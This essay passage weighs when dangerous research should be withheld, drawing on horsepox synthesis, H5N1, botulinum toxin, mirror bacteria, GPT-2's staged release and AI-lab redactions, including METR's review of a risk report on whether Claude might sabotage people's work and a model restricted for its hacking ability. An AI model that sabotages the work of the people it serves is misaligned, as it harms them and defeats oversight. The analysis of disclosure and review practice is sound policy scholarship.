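The two H5N1 papers also went to different journals, *Science* and *Nature*, but one board advised on both. Arturo Casadevall, the editor of another journal, wanted a national board that editors could consult about papers like the one on horsepox, and Inglesby made a similar proposal. A single board prevents authors from shopping around for a lenient reviewer, but its mistakes, including wrongful refusals, affect everyone. It therefore needs an appeals process, and its decisions would have to cover patents and conference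 talks as well as journal articles. An American board would still have had limited power over the Canadian horsepox team.

### Seven reviewers who agreed

The PLOS ONE committee's roughly seven members discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks. They concluded that it contained no new information that specifically enabled anyone to make smallpox, and that the benefits, especially for vaccines, outweighed the risks. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) quotes their statement and objects that it offered no evidence for the benefits and understated what was new.

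The committee's chair, Grant McFadden, is a poxvirus expert who sat on the WHO's smallpox committee and knew Evans well. He told NPR that the members had enough expertise among themselves, and they did not consult outside security experts. Casadevall replied that an editor who understands the science may still be unable to judge how others could misuse it. Meanwhile, worried outsiders, including Inglesby, were writing to the journal. Another letter writer asked why the journal could not hold back some details to allow a wider discussion. Ron Atlas, a member of the committee, saw the letters only a few days before publication, but he did not think they would have changed his mind.

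PLOS ONE's procedure looked like a group decision, with several reviewers, a written conclusion and no dissent. But if specialists in one field all tend to underrate the danger of their own techniques, consulting seven of them is little better than consulting one. McFadden's knowledge of poxviruses was indispensable, and nobody has shown that his judgement was wrong. But the committee could have kept him as an adviser and given the chair to somebody who did not know the author. It could also have read the letters before it voted.

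### Whether the curse was at work

In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis of horsepox virus was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined 100 scientists each deciding in good faith whether to make the virus. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who heard about the experiment at his first meeting of the WHO committee, called it "a unilateral act".

The unilateralist's curse fits this case in some ways. Evans said that many other scientists could have done the work, and he had not asked the WHO committee for permission although he was a member. The release also cannot be undone. But the model assumes a shared goal, and Tonix stood to receive a government voucher for a successful vaccine, which it could have sold for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans said he would gain nothing personally from vaccine sales, though he worked for the company as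 a consultant. If money influenced the decision, the remedy is to address conflicts of interest, since a vote among companies with similar financial interests would not help.

Lewis had good reason to put his title as a question, because experts still disagree about whether the paper did more harm than good.

Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, used the case to argue for two changes. She wanted groups to make such decisions collectively, because American policy left them mainly to individual researchers. The unilateralist's curse supports this change but not the second, which was for funders, scientists and publishers to prove there was no danger before going ahead, because she thought the risks were too uncertain to weigh against the benefits.

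The PLOS ONE committee made its decision collectively, and the journal still published the paper. Requiring proof of safety would probably have stopped it, but would also have stopped both H5N1 papers and much ordinary work on disease, because nobody can prove that a result about a dangerous virus is harmless. Lentzos is right that the risks are uncertain, but so are the consequences of withholding a result that somebody may need.

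### How much the paper gave away

The paper's defenders think publication changed little. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded before publication, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, that such work was technically difficult and would remain so afterwards. DiEuliis and Gronvall later added that the published account was not a recipe for smallpox and would mainly help people who were already very experienced. They also pointed out that the United States had enough smallpox vaccine for most of its population and that doctors would quickly detect an outbreak. Noyce and Evans agreed that the work requires advanced training and facilities that few people have.

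Evans also argued that the paper contained nothing new to specialists. In CIDRAP News' *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, he said that many scientists could make a poxvirus without a blueprint. On this view, non-specialists would fail even with the paper.

That leaves out people in between, who have most of the necessary skills but lack some specialised knowledge. Endy, a leading synthetic biologist, seems to be one of them. He told NPR, "There are things in this paper that I wouldn't know how to do". He declined to name them, to avoid drawing attention to the most useful parts. McFadden thought the technical advance was fairly minor. A committee with a synthetic biologist on it could have examined this disagreement in private.

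Smallpox has not returned since the paper came out, but this is weak evidence that publishing it was safe. Even if publication had added a one in a thousand chance of disaster each year, we would most likely have seen no disaster yet.

With a disaster this large, much depends on the size of the benefit. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the scientific case for horsepox as a smallpox vaccine was weak and the commercial case even weaker. The United States already stockpiled a vaccine that was safer than the older ones that had caused heart problems. DiEuliis and Gronvall replied that stockpiles expire and that the government does invest in new technology, and listed other possible uses, such as cancer treatments. When NPR asked Evans whether horsepox would make a better vaccine, he said he could argue either side depending on the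 day of the week. If the benefit is that doubtful, even a small increase in the risk of smallpox could make the stakes ratio high.

Inglesby's narrower argument, that Tonix could have tested horsepox as a vaccine without publishing how Evans's team made the virus, is harder to answer. The committee counted the vaccine as a benefit of publication, though much of that benefit came from the research and would have existed without publication. Reviewers of an AI finding could make the same mistake by crediting a paper with everything its method might achieve, instead of asking what outsiders would gain from reading it.

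The publicity may have done as much harm as the technical details. Before the paper came out, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said in Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* that he was less worried about the work than about telling the world that it had succeeded. This is an attention hazard, and critics added to it whenever they explained to journalists why the paper was dangerous, which they could hardly avoid if they objected in public. A confidential channel, open before the news broke, would have let them object privately.

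Public concern was also erratic. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that almost nobody reacted when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. People may have concluded that such work adds little to the danger, or they may have stopped paying attention. A review process that starts only when outsiders complain will treat similar findings very differently.

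### A secret that protected a mistake

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. They asked to publish their papers without the toxin's genetic sequence, which would normally go into a public database, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available.

Withholding the sequence was a reasonable precaution on the evidence the researchers had. It affected only one piece of information, and it seemed clear that the sequence could be released once somebody developed an antitoxin. But Lewis and colleagues point out that restricting access to the sequence and the toxin also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria that produce the toxin, they found that, contrary to the original claims, existing antitoxins worked and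 the sequence was less unusual than the researchers had thought.

The journal had withheld the sequence because of a claim that few people could check without it. The same problem can arise with any secret whose importance depends on one group's measurements.

It is less certain how much the secrecy delayed the correction. Withholding the sequence almost certainly delayed its comparison with known toxins, which other scientists could have done as soon as they saw it. Testing the antitoxins required the bacteria themselves, and sharing dangerous bacteria takes time even without secrecy. Lewis and colleagues think the restrictions probably made it harder to develop a treatment, but they do not estimate the delay. A treatment already existed, but if the original claim had been correct, the same restrictions would have slowed work on a treatment that people needed.

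Lewis and colleagues also thought the toxin might at worst serve as a new weapon of terror but would not cause a global catastrophe, because such poisons are hard to spread over large numbers of people. They therefore leaned towards at least limited disclosure. A few independent laboratories could have received the sequence and the bacteria immediately, under an agreement to keep them secure. The original researchers would then have learned of their mistake sooner, without any more information reaching the public.

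### Reviewing the plan before the result

By the time a journal receives a paper, many people may already know its main finding. Before PLOS ONE's reviewers voted, Evans had told the WHO committee about horsepox and Tonix had issued a press release. Fouchier had presented his H5N1 work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, months before the board recommended redacting it.

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, argued that scientists usually discuss safety after disclosure, when they should do so before it. He blamed competition, which leads most scientists to keep their plans secret so that nobody else can publish first. They therefore lose the chance to hear about a safer approach. Esvelt thought that if other experts had known of the plan to make horsepox, they could have suggested less risky ways to get the same benefits.

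Under Esvelt's proposal, researchers in the most sensitive fields would register their plans confidentially before starting. Experts from several fields who had no conflicts of interest would then review the plans and suggest changes. National boards or existing grant panels could do this work. Esvelt suggested trying this first with projects to make viruses that infect mammals. He also favoured early review for gene drives, which spread an engineered change through a wild population, but he preferred that this research be fully open. He gave as reasons that the experts he had consulted thought gene drives would be difficult to misuse, and that gene drives alter an environment everyone shares.

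The horsepox project shows what an early review could have found. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a natural sample of horsepox. Evans learned this in 2014 but did not pursue it, because he feared that some old restriction might prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine based on the sample. Lederman told NPR that he did not hear of the sample until February 2017, when the synthetic virus already existed, and that he would not have wanted to make the virus if he had known. A reviewer who asked in 2015 whether the project was necessary might have prevented the dispute, which the PLOS ONE committee could no longer do.

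Early review has drawbacks. It tells more people about an idea before anyone knows whether it works, and reviewers may steal or leak it. It also cannot catch a surprise such as the cheap training method. Lewis and colleagues accept that nobody could have predicted many of the hazards that have arisen in biology. Esvelt predicted that early advice would speed up research overall, but nobody had tested this, so he proposed trials. Inglesby put most weight on review before funding and kept a decision not to publish as a last resort.

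An AI laboratory can do this more easily than a university because it already decides which projects to pay for. It could also send any surprising results to the panel that reviewed the plan. If a different panel reviewed the results, a researcher whose plan had drawn objections would get a second chance with people who had not heard those objections.

### A warning about mirror life

Esvelt later took part in a project that came closer to his ideal. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth mainly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. They recommended that nobody create one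 unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

Nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, and the authors thought doing so was probably at least a decade away. They had discussed the danger in private for months before publishing the article and a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had an interest in the research going ahead. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up that aim. The group also included Endy, Inglesby and David Relman, who had all expressed concern about horsepox.

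This large and cautious group decided to publish. The warning could attract somebody malicious, but that person would still face years of difficult research. Scientists innocently working towards mirror cells needed to know about the danger, and publishing would let funders stop supporting such work before anyone's career or company depended on it. By contrast, reviewers saw the H5N1 and horsepox papers only after the experiments had succeeded, too late to influence whether anyone did them.

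The 38 signatures exaggerate how much agreement there was, because the signers were volunteers whom the warning had convinced, not members of a panel that voted unanimously. Nobody has published a count of the experts who saw the argument and declined to join. The group also had an easier task than most reviewers, since the work it opposed had few immediate benefits. The scientists still supported research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

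### American policy and the cost of saying no

American rules on dangerous biological research depend largely on who pays for it. The government issued a policy on dual-use research on March 29, 2012, the day the board's second H5N1 meeting began. The policy applied to government-funded work on a list of dangerous organisms. As Lentzos noted, it would not have covered the horsepox experiment even if the work had been done in the United States, because horsepox was not on the list and the experiment was privately funded.

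In 2017 the government added a special review of funding for experiments that might create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Inglesby welcomed this but complained that scientists had not been told clearly who carried out the reviews or how. A broader policy, published in May 2024, combined the two systems and was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

One day before that date, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. At least until they did, agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning certain experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. The order also called for a strategy on research without government funding, the gap that horsepox had exposed. Officials missed the deadline in September 2025, which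 prolonged the suspension without anyone having to decide to continue it.

The order also gives officials good reason to refuse experiments whenever they are unsure. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and their institutions can be penalised too, but an official who stops a harmless experiment faces no comparable penalty. Journal editors have a milder version of the same incentive, since publishing a dangerous paper can damage a journal's reputation, while few outsiders will hear about a useful paper it rejected.

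Reviewers rarely have to explain a decision to publish or withhold research in enough detail for others to learn from it. Inglesby wanted PLOS ONE to publish its committee's deliberations on horsepox. The case for publishing deliberations is just as good when reviewers withhold something, although they may have to leave out the dangerous details. An earlier decision in Australia shows what they would need to consider. In 2001, scientists there unexpectedly made a more lethal form of mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought publication was safer partly because another group might otherwise make the same mistake with a more dangerous virus. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. If the government had suppressed the paper, that work might not have happened, and nobody could have blamed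 the officials for its absence.

Reviewers who withhold a finding should write down who needs it for defensive work and how those people will get it. Someone else should check later whether they received it. In the botulinum toxin case, it would have been enough to ask after six months whether an independent laboratory had tested the existing antitoxins.

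## Choosing a form of release between silence and full publication

Reviewers who can only approve or reject a paper have to treat every part of it alike. The H5N1 board proposed redaction as a middle course, but the plan proved impractical. AI laboratories have more choices. They can treat the parts of a finding differently, let people use a model without letting them download it, or release a weaker version and observe the effects.

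### What each form of release protects against

| Form of release | What it handles well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A danger that a defence, such as a software fix, will soon remove | Somebody else publishes first, or nobody reopens the question |
| Redaction | A data hazard confined to a few details | Readers can reconstruct the details, or need them to check the work |
| Results without methods | A development hazard that lies in the method | The result shows rivals what is possible, and outsiders cannot test it |
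| Sharing with named recipients | An enemy hazard, when defenders need the information too | A recipient leaks it, or the people who most need it are left out |
| Staged release | A product hazard, when people can observe misuse | The finding has no weaker version, or the misuse is invisible |

In a staged release, a developer publishes a system in steps over a period set in advance, and uses the time between steps to look for misuse and study possible harms. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), there is no standard period, and serious research on social effects can take weeks, months or even years. The method suits AI models, which come in different sizes, but not a training trick that fits in one sentence, because the trick has no weaker version to release first. Staged release also only delays full publication unless the developer is willing to stop because of what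 people did with an earlier step.

Sharing with named recipients depends on their discretion, and hosting a model depends on security. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before it released the weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a suitable computer could run. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. As with reviewers, the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access, so a laboratory that shares a model should count those people, not their organisations. Four partners that each give ten people access add forty people who could leak it.

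### GPT-2, released in four steps

OpenAI used most of these forms for GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 it published a paper about the model and released the version with the fewest parameters, the weights a model learns in training. It withheld the three larger versions and the training data.

| Date in 2019 | Size of model released | What OpenAI published with it |
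|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions and a simple program for detecting it |
| August | 774 million | A report on the model's social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and code for a better detector |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's reasons for releasing its language model in stages in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The company worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It wanted time to study each version before releasing a bigger one, and to give researchers and the public time to adapt. OpenAI published its ideas and withheld the finished product, whereas MIRI kept its ideas private.

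OpenAI also gave four universities and institutes access to the larger models or to the text they produced. Partners could not pass a model on, had to report on their work every four weeks, and had to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. This protected researchers whose results were embarrassing, although OpenAI would have decided what counted as a safety ground. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering.

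Research by OpenAI's partners showed that the worry was reasonable. In a Cornell University study, people found fake news stories from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 credible about 66 per cent of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was around 75 per cent, statistically similar to real articles from the *New York Times*. The researchers had picked the best stories by hand. When they automated the selection, the difference between the two largest versions was smaller than that between the 355-million and 774-million ones. Staged release can produce this kind of evidence, and by November it had given OpenAI reason to think that releasing the largest version would add less danger than the previous release had.

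OpenAI found little misuse. Its staff watched public forums where people had previously spread disinformation, and saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but only a few explicit plans. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI's warning had created a small attention hazard.

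Such monitoring is better at detecting misuse by amateurs than by governments. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that amateurs are misusing the model, and the same chance that a state-backed group is. If monitoring would catch amateurs half the time, seeing nothing lowers the chance that they are misusing it to about 11 per cent. If it would catch a state-backed group only one time in twenty, the chance for that group falls only to about 19 per cent. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limit and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

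The delay also produced a modest defence, a new OpenAI detector that recognised text from the largest version with about 95 per cent accuracy. If one post in a hundred on a website were machine-written, and a detector were right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of post, about five out of six of the posts it flagged would have been written by people.

### Two replications

OpenAI could delay only its own release. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model the same size as GPT-2 in about a week. He published his code and planned to release the model on July 1 unless someone convinced him not to.

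After talking to other researchers, including people at OpenAI, Leahy decided to hold his model back. He also learned that he had tested it incorrectly. On one standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, his model scored about 44 and OpenAI's scored about 19. Leahy came to think his model might be less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. Withholding it therefore did little to protect the public, though he thought releasing it would undermine his argument for caution. As with the botulinum toxin, showing the work to outsiders revealed that it was less dangerous than its author had thought.

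Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, made the opposite choice in August and released their model, about three months before OpenAI released its largest one. They explained in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no previous experience with language models, so a great many other people could build one too. They also argued that such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

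The Brown graduate students' most lasting contribution may have been their substitute for the training data OpenAI didn't publish. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month in 2023. OpenAI's worries about fake news applied much less directly to the data than to the model, so the withheld part that would most clearly have helped researchers was probably not the most dangerous one.

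This was a unilateralist situation in most respects. Several groups had a similar model or could soon build one, any of them could release it, and nobody could recall it afterwards. They also all seem to have wanted useful research with little misuse. Their judgements were not fully independent, since everyone had read OpenAI's warning. OpenAI did not know how many such groups existed. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that before the announcement they were unsure how soon other laboratories would have similar systems, and that afterwards they mostly could not find out how replication efforts were going. They recommended that laboratories talk to one another before publishing. Leahy's advance notice served the same purpose by giving people who disagreed with him time to respond.

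GPT-2 is a clear example of how one group can decide for the rest, but a poor test of whether that does harm. The most optimistic group ended the secrecy for everyone after about six months instead of nine. But the unilateralist's curse causes damage only when the release is harmful on balance, and there is little sign that this one was. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argued for releasing the full model, though with stated uncertainty. If that argument was right, the students corrected a mistake. A majority vote might have made them wait until November, which would have done little harm either.

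### What Clark said five years later

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when it decided how to release GPT-2, reconsidered that decision in 2024 while working at Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his conclusion that people who understand a technology can often foresee what will happen, but have "a poor record" of predicting when it will happen, on what scale and how bad it will be. Clark called this a big problem when people use imagined future risks to justify present policies. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

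Clark's remark supports staged release better than it supports either silence or immediate publication. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were premature, but it had planned to look for evidence and revisit its decision, so the mistake delayed full release by only nine months. A laboratory that withheld the model by default might never have discovered that it was wrong. Clark also warned that policy is a ratchet, because governments rarely give up powers. He was talking about regulation, but a laboratory's secrecy rules can tighten in the same way if nobody has to justify keeping them.

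### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

The value of such a head start depends on how long it lasts. Suppose defenders can repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. They will then repair 36 per cent of the flaws in two months and 79 per cent in seven. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found the gain in discovering them less clear. Attackers need to exploit a flaw, while defenders mainly need to find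 and fix it, so this evidence is stronger support for keeping the model from attackers than for the claim that defenders benefited from it.

Anthropic ended restricted access to this class of model after about two months. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The company now restricted what people could do with the model instead of who could use it. It could do this because the model ran on computers it controlled. OpenAI could not do this with GPT-2 once people had downloaded the weights.

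Anthropic's competitors were also catching up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's recent models had shown transformative abilities in cybersecurity. Once several companies have such models, the least careful of them determines what attackers can use. Restricting one model still gives defenders time, but only until a comparable model with weaker safeguards appears.

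### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

The secret in the next case was more like the training trick. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had access to internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

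Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

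Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the causes of Anthropic's speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called the decision a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

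This is a reasonable argument, and McCandlish deserves credit for stating the commercial motive openly. If faster AI research is dangerous, a list of what makes it faster is a development hazard, but the list would also help people outside the company decide whether the danger is real. Zvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) A government could use that analysis to decide how urgently to act, while a rival could use it to decide which obstacles to remove first. Redacting a public document can't keep the information from the rival without also keeping it from the government, so the company would have to share it with the government privately.

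A smaller omission is harder to defend. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

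The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close and how uncertain it was. Rivals would have learned nothing about how to go faster from "about two, and possibly more", though they might have learned a little about how far ahead Anthropic was. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

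### What Kaplan published a month later

A few weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI and Anthropic both released the kind of figures that companies usually keep private. OpenAI went first, publishing the "pretraining loss" of its models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts what comes next, so lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* calls such figures closely guarded trade secrets.

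Pachocki wanted laboratories to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and to pass each limit only after getting better at understanding and monitoring their models. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked the company and said it had shared more than Anthropic had.

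Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with the equivalent curve for Claude. He welcomed shared measures but thought the loss alone was a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives some of his figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on a combined measure of ability rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a higher loss of 0.902 but scored 149, so a limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

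Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress.

The November redactions and the December figures fit the same policy of publishing results without methods. Anthropic let METR say how fast its models were improving, and Kaplan said roughly how much computation they took, but neither explained how Anthropic had done it. The policy is sensible, but it still gives rivals some useful information. As with the training trick, a rival may search for a saving just because it learns that one is possible, and a developer that thought it needed far more computing power to match Claude now has a similar reason to search.

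Anthropic must have decided that the benefit of Kaplan's disclosure outweighed this risk. It may well have been right, since policymakers who rely on computing power to identify dangerous models need to know how little of it some leading models use. The decision shows that "could accelerate other developers" cannot be the only test. The company has to weigh how much a fact would help rivals against how much the public needs it, and in METR's case outsiders cannot see what it considered on either side.

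### When a safety secret looks like a trade secret

A company with both safety and commercial motives for secrecy never has to find out which one led it to withhold research, so Bostrom's warning about special interests applies even to sincere people.

Some secrecy is openly commercial. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. That same month, Anthropic (2025) asked a US court to seal parts of a hearing transcript that revealed the names, sources and contents of its training datasets. It called how it acquires data one of its most closely guarded trade secrets and argued that disclosure would harm it competitively. In its public documents, Anthropic describes its data only in broad categories, such as public web pages and material from paid contractors. Stanford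 CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores companies' openness, gave it credit for that description. A reader who saw the same details missing from a risk report, and didn't know about the court filing, could easily mistake the omission for a safety precaution.

No single sign can separate the two kinds of secrecy, but several questions help.

| Question | What a safety motive would predict | What suggests self-interest |
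|---|---|---|
| Has an outsider seen the withheld material? | Yes, and they may object in public | No, or only somebody who depends on the company |
| Who else may see it? | Regulators and defenders, but not reckless developers | Nobody who could criticise the company |
| What does secrecy cost the company? | Sales, credit or reputation | Nothing |
| Which facts stay secret? | Those that would help somebody do harm | Mainly embarrassing ones |
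| When will the secrecy end? | On a review date, or when a stated condition is met | Whenever the company likes |

An outsider's opinion is most useful when the company gives a reason for each redaction. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic had labelled four redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found most of the labels appropriate, but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and that the safety redaction was partly for operational security. METR had a reservation about some of the information in one passage, but thought that disclosing the redacted material would do Anthropic some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. For its earlier *Review of the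 Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also compared redacted and unredacted drafts, and on balance found those redactions justified.

A company can withhold evidence without redacting anything. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no redactions for METR to assess, yet it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out. Readers may not notice omitted evidence, whereas a blacked-out passage at least shows them where to ask questions. Reviewers should therefore check for omissions as well as redactions.

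The outside reviewer also has to be free to disagree. Suppose a reader initially thinks a redaction is equally likely to be honest or self-serving, and that the reviewer would endorse 90 per cent of honest redactions. If the reviewer would endorse only 30 per cent of self-serving ones, an endorsement raises the chance that the redaction is honest to 75 per cent. If the reviewer is afraid of losing access and would endorse 70 per cent of self-serving ones, the chance rises only to 56 per cent. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR's public criticism of the August report is good evidence that it is willing to disagree.

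Courts go further, because a judge decides what stays secret instead of commenting on the company's decision. *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), from a copyright lawsuit against Anthropic, sets out the American rule. A party that wants to keep a document secret needs "compelling reasons" if the document bears more than tangentially on the merits of the case, and "good cause" if it does not. The burden of proof is on the party that wants secrecy, which is the reverse of withholding by default. An AI regulator could apply a similar rule to risk reports. It would see the full reports, let companies withhold what would help others build dangerous systems, and publish the rest.

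Fear of speeding up other developers is a much weaker reason to withhold a method from regulators, who do not build models, than from those developers. Regulators can leak the method, so they should have to protect it. If a company refuses them access even on those terms, it is probably worried about something other than speeding up other developers.

When withholding something costs a company money, that is a useful sign that its safety reason is sincere, because the cost is hard to fake. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone it turned away when it restricted Mythos Preview, though it also gained publicity for having built something so powerful. Redacting the causes of its speed-up involved no such loss, and it protected Anthropic's lead two weeks before the company first sold shares to the public. The safety reason may still be true, but Anthropic would probably have made many of the same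 redactions without it.

A review date limits the damage if the company was wrong or insincere, but it shows little about motive. DeepMind's reported embargo, for example, was commercial even though it ended after six months. McCandlish said that Anthropic would keep assessing its decision, but he did not say when it would do so or whether any government had seen the evidence.

The November redactions do fairly well on these tests. METR saw the evidence, described the gaps and stated its conclusions freely, and Anthropic admitted its commercial motive. The August wording does worse, because it left out doubt that would have helped readers judge the risk and could hardly have helped a rival build anything. Anthropic could settle some of the remaining uncertainty by asking METR to review each redacted passage again after six months and report how many of the methods other laboratories had found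 independently.
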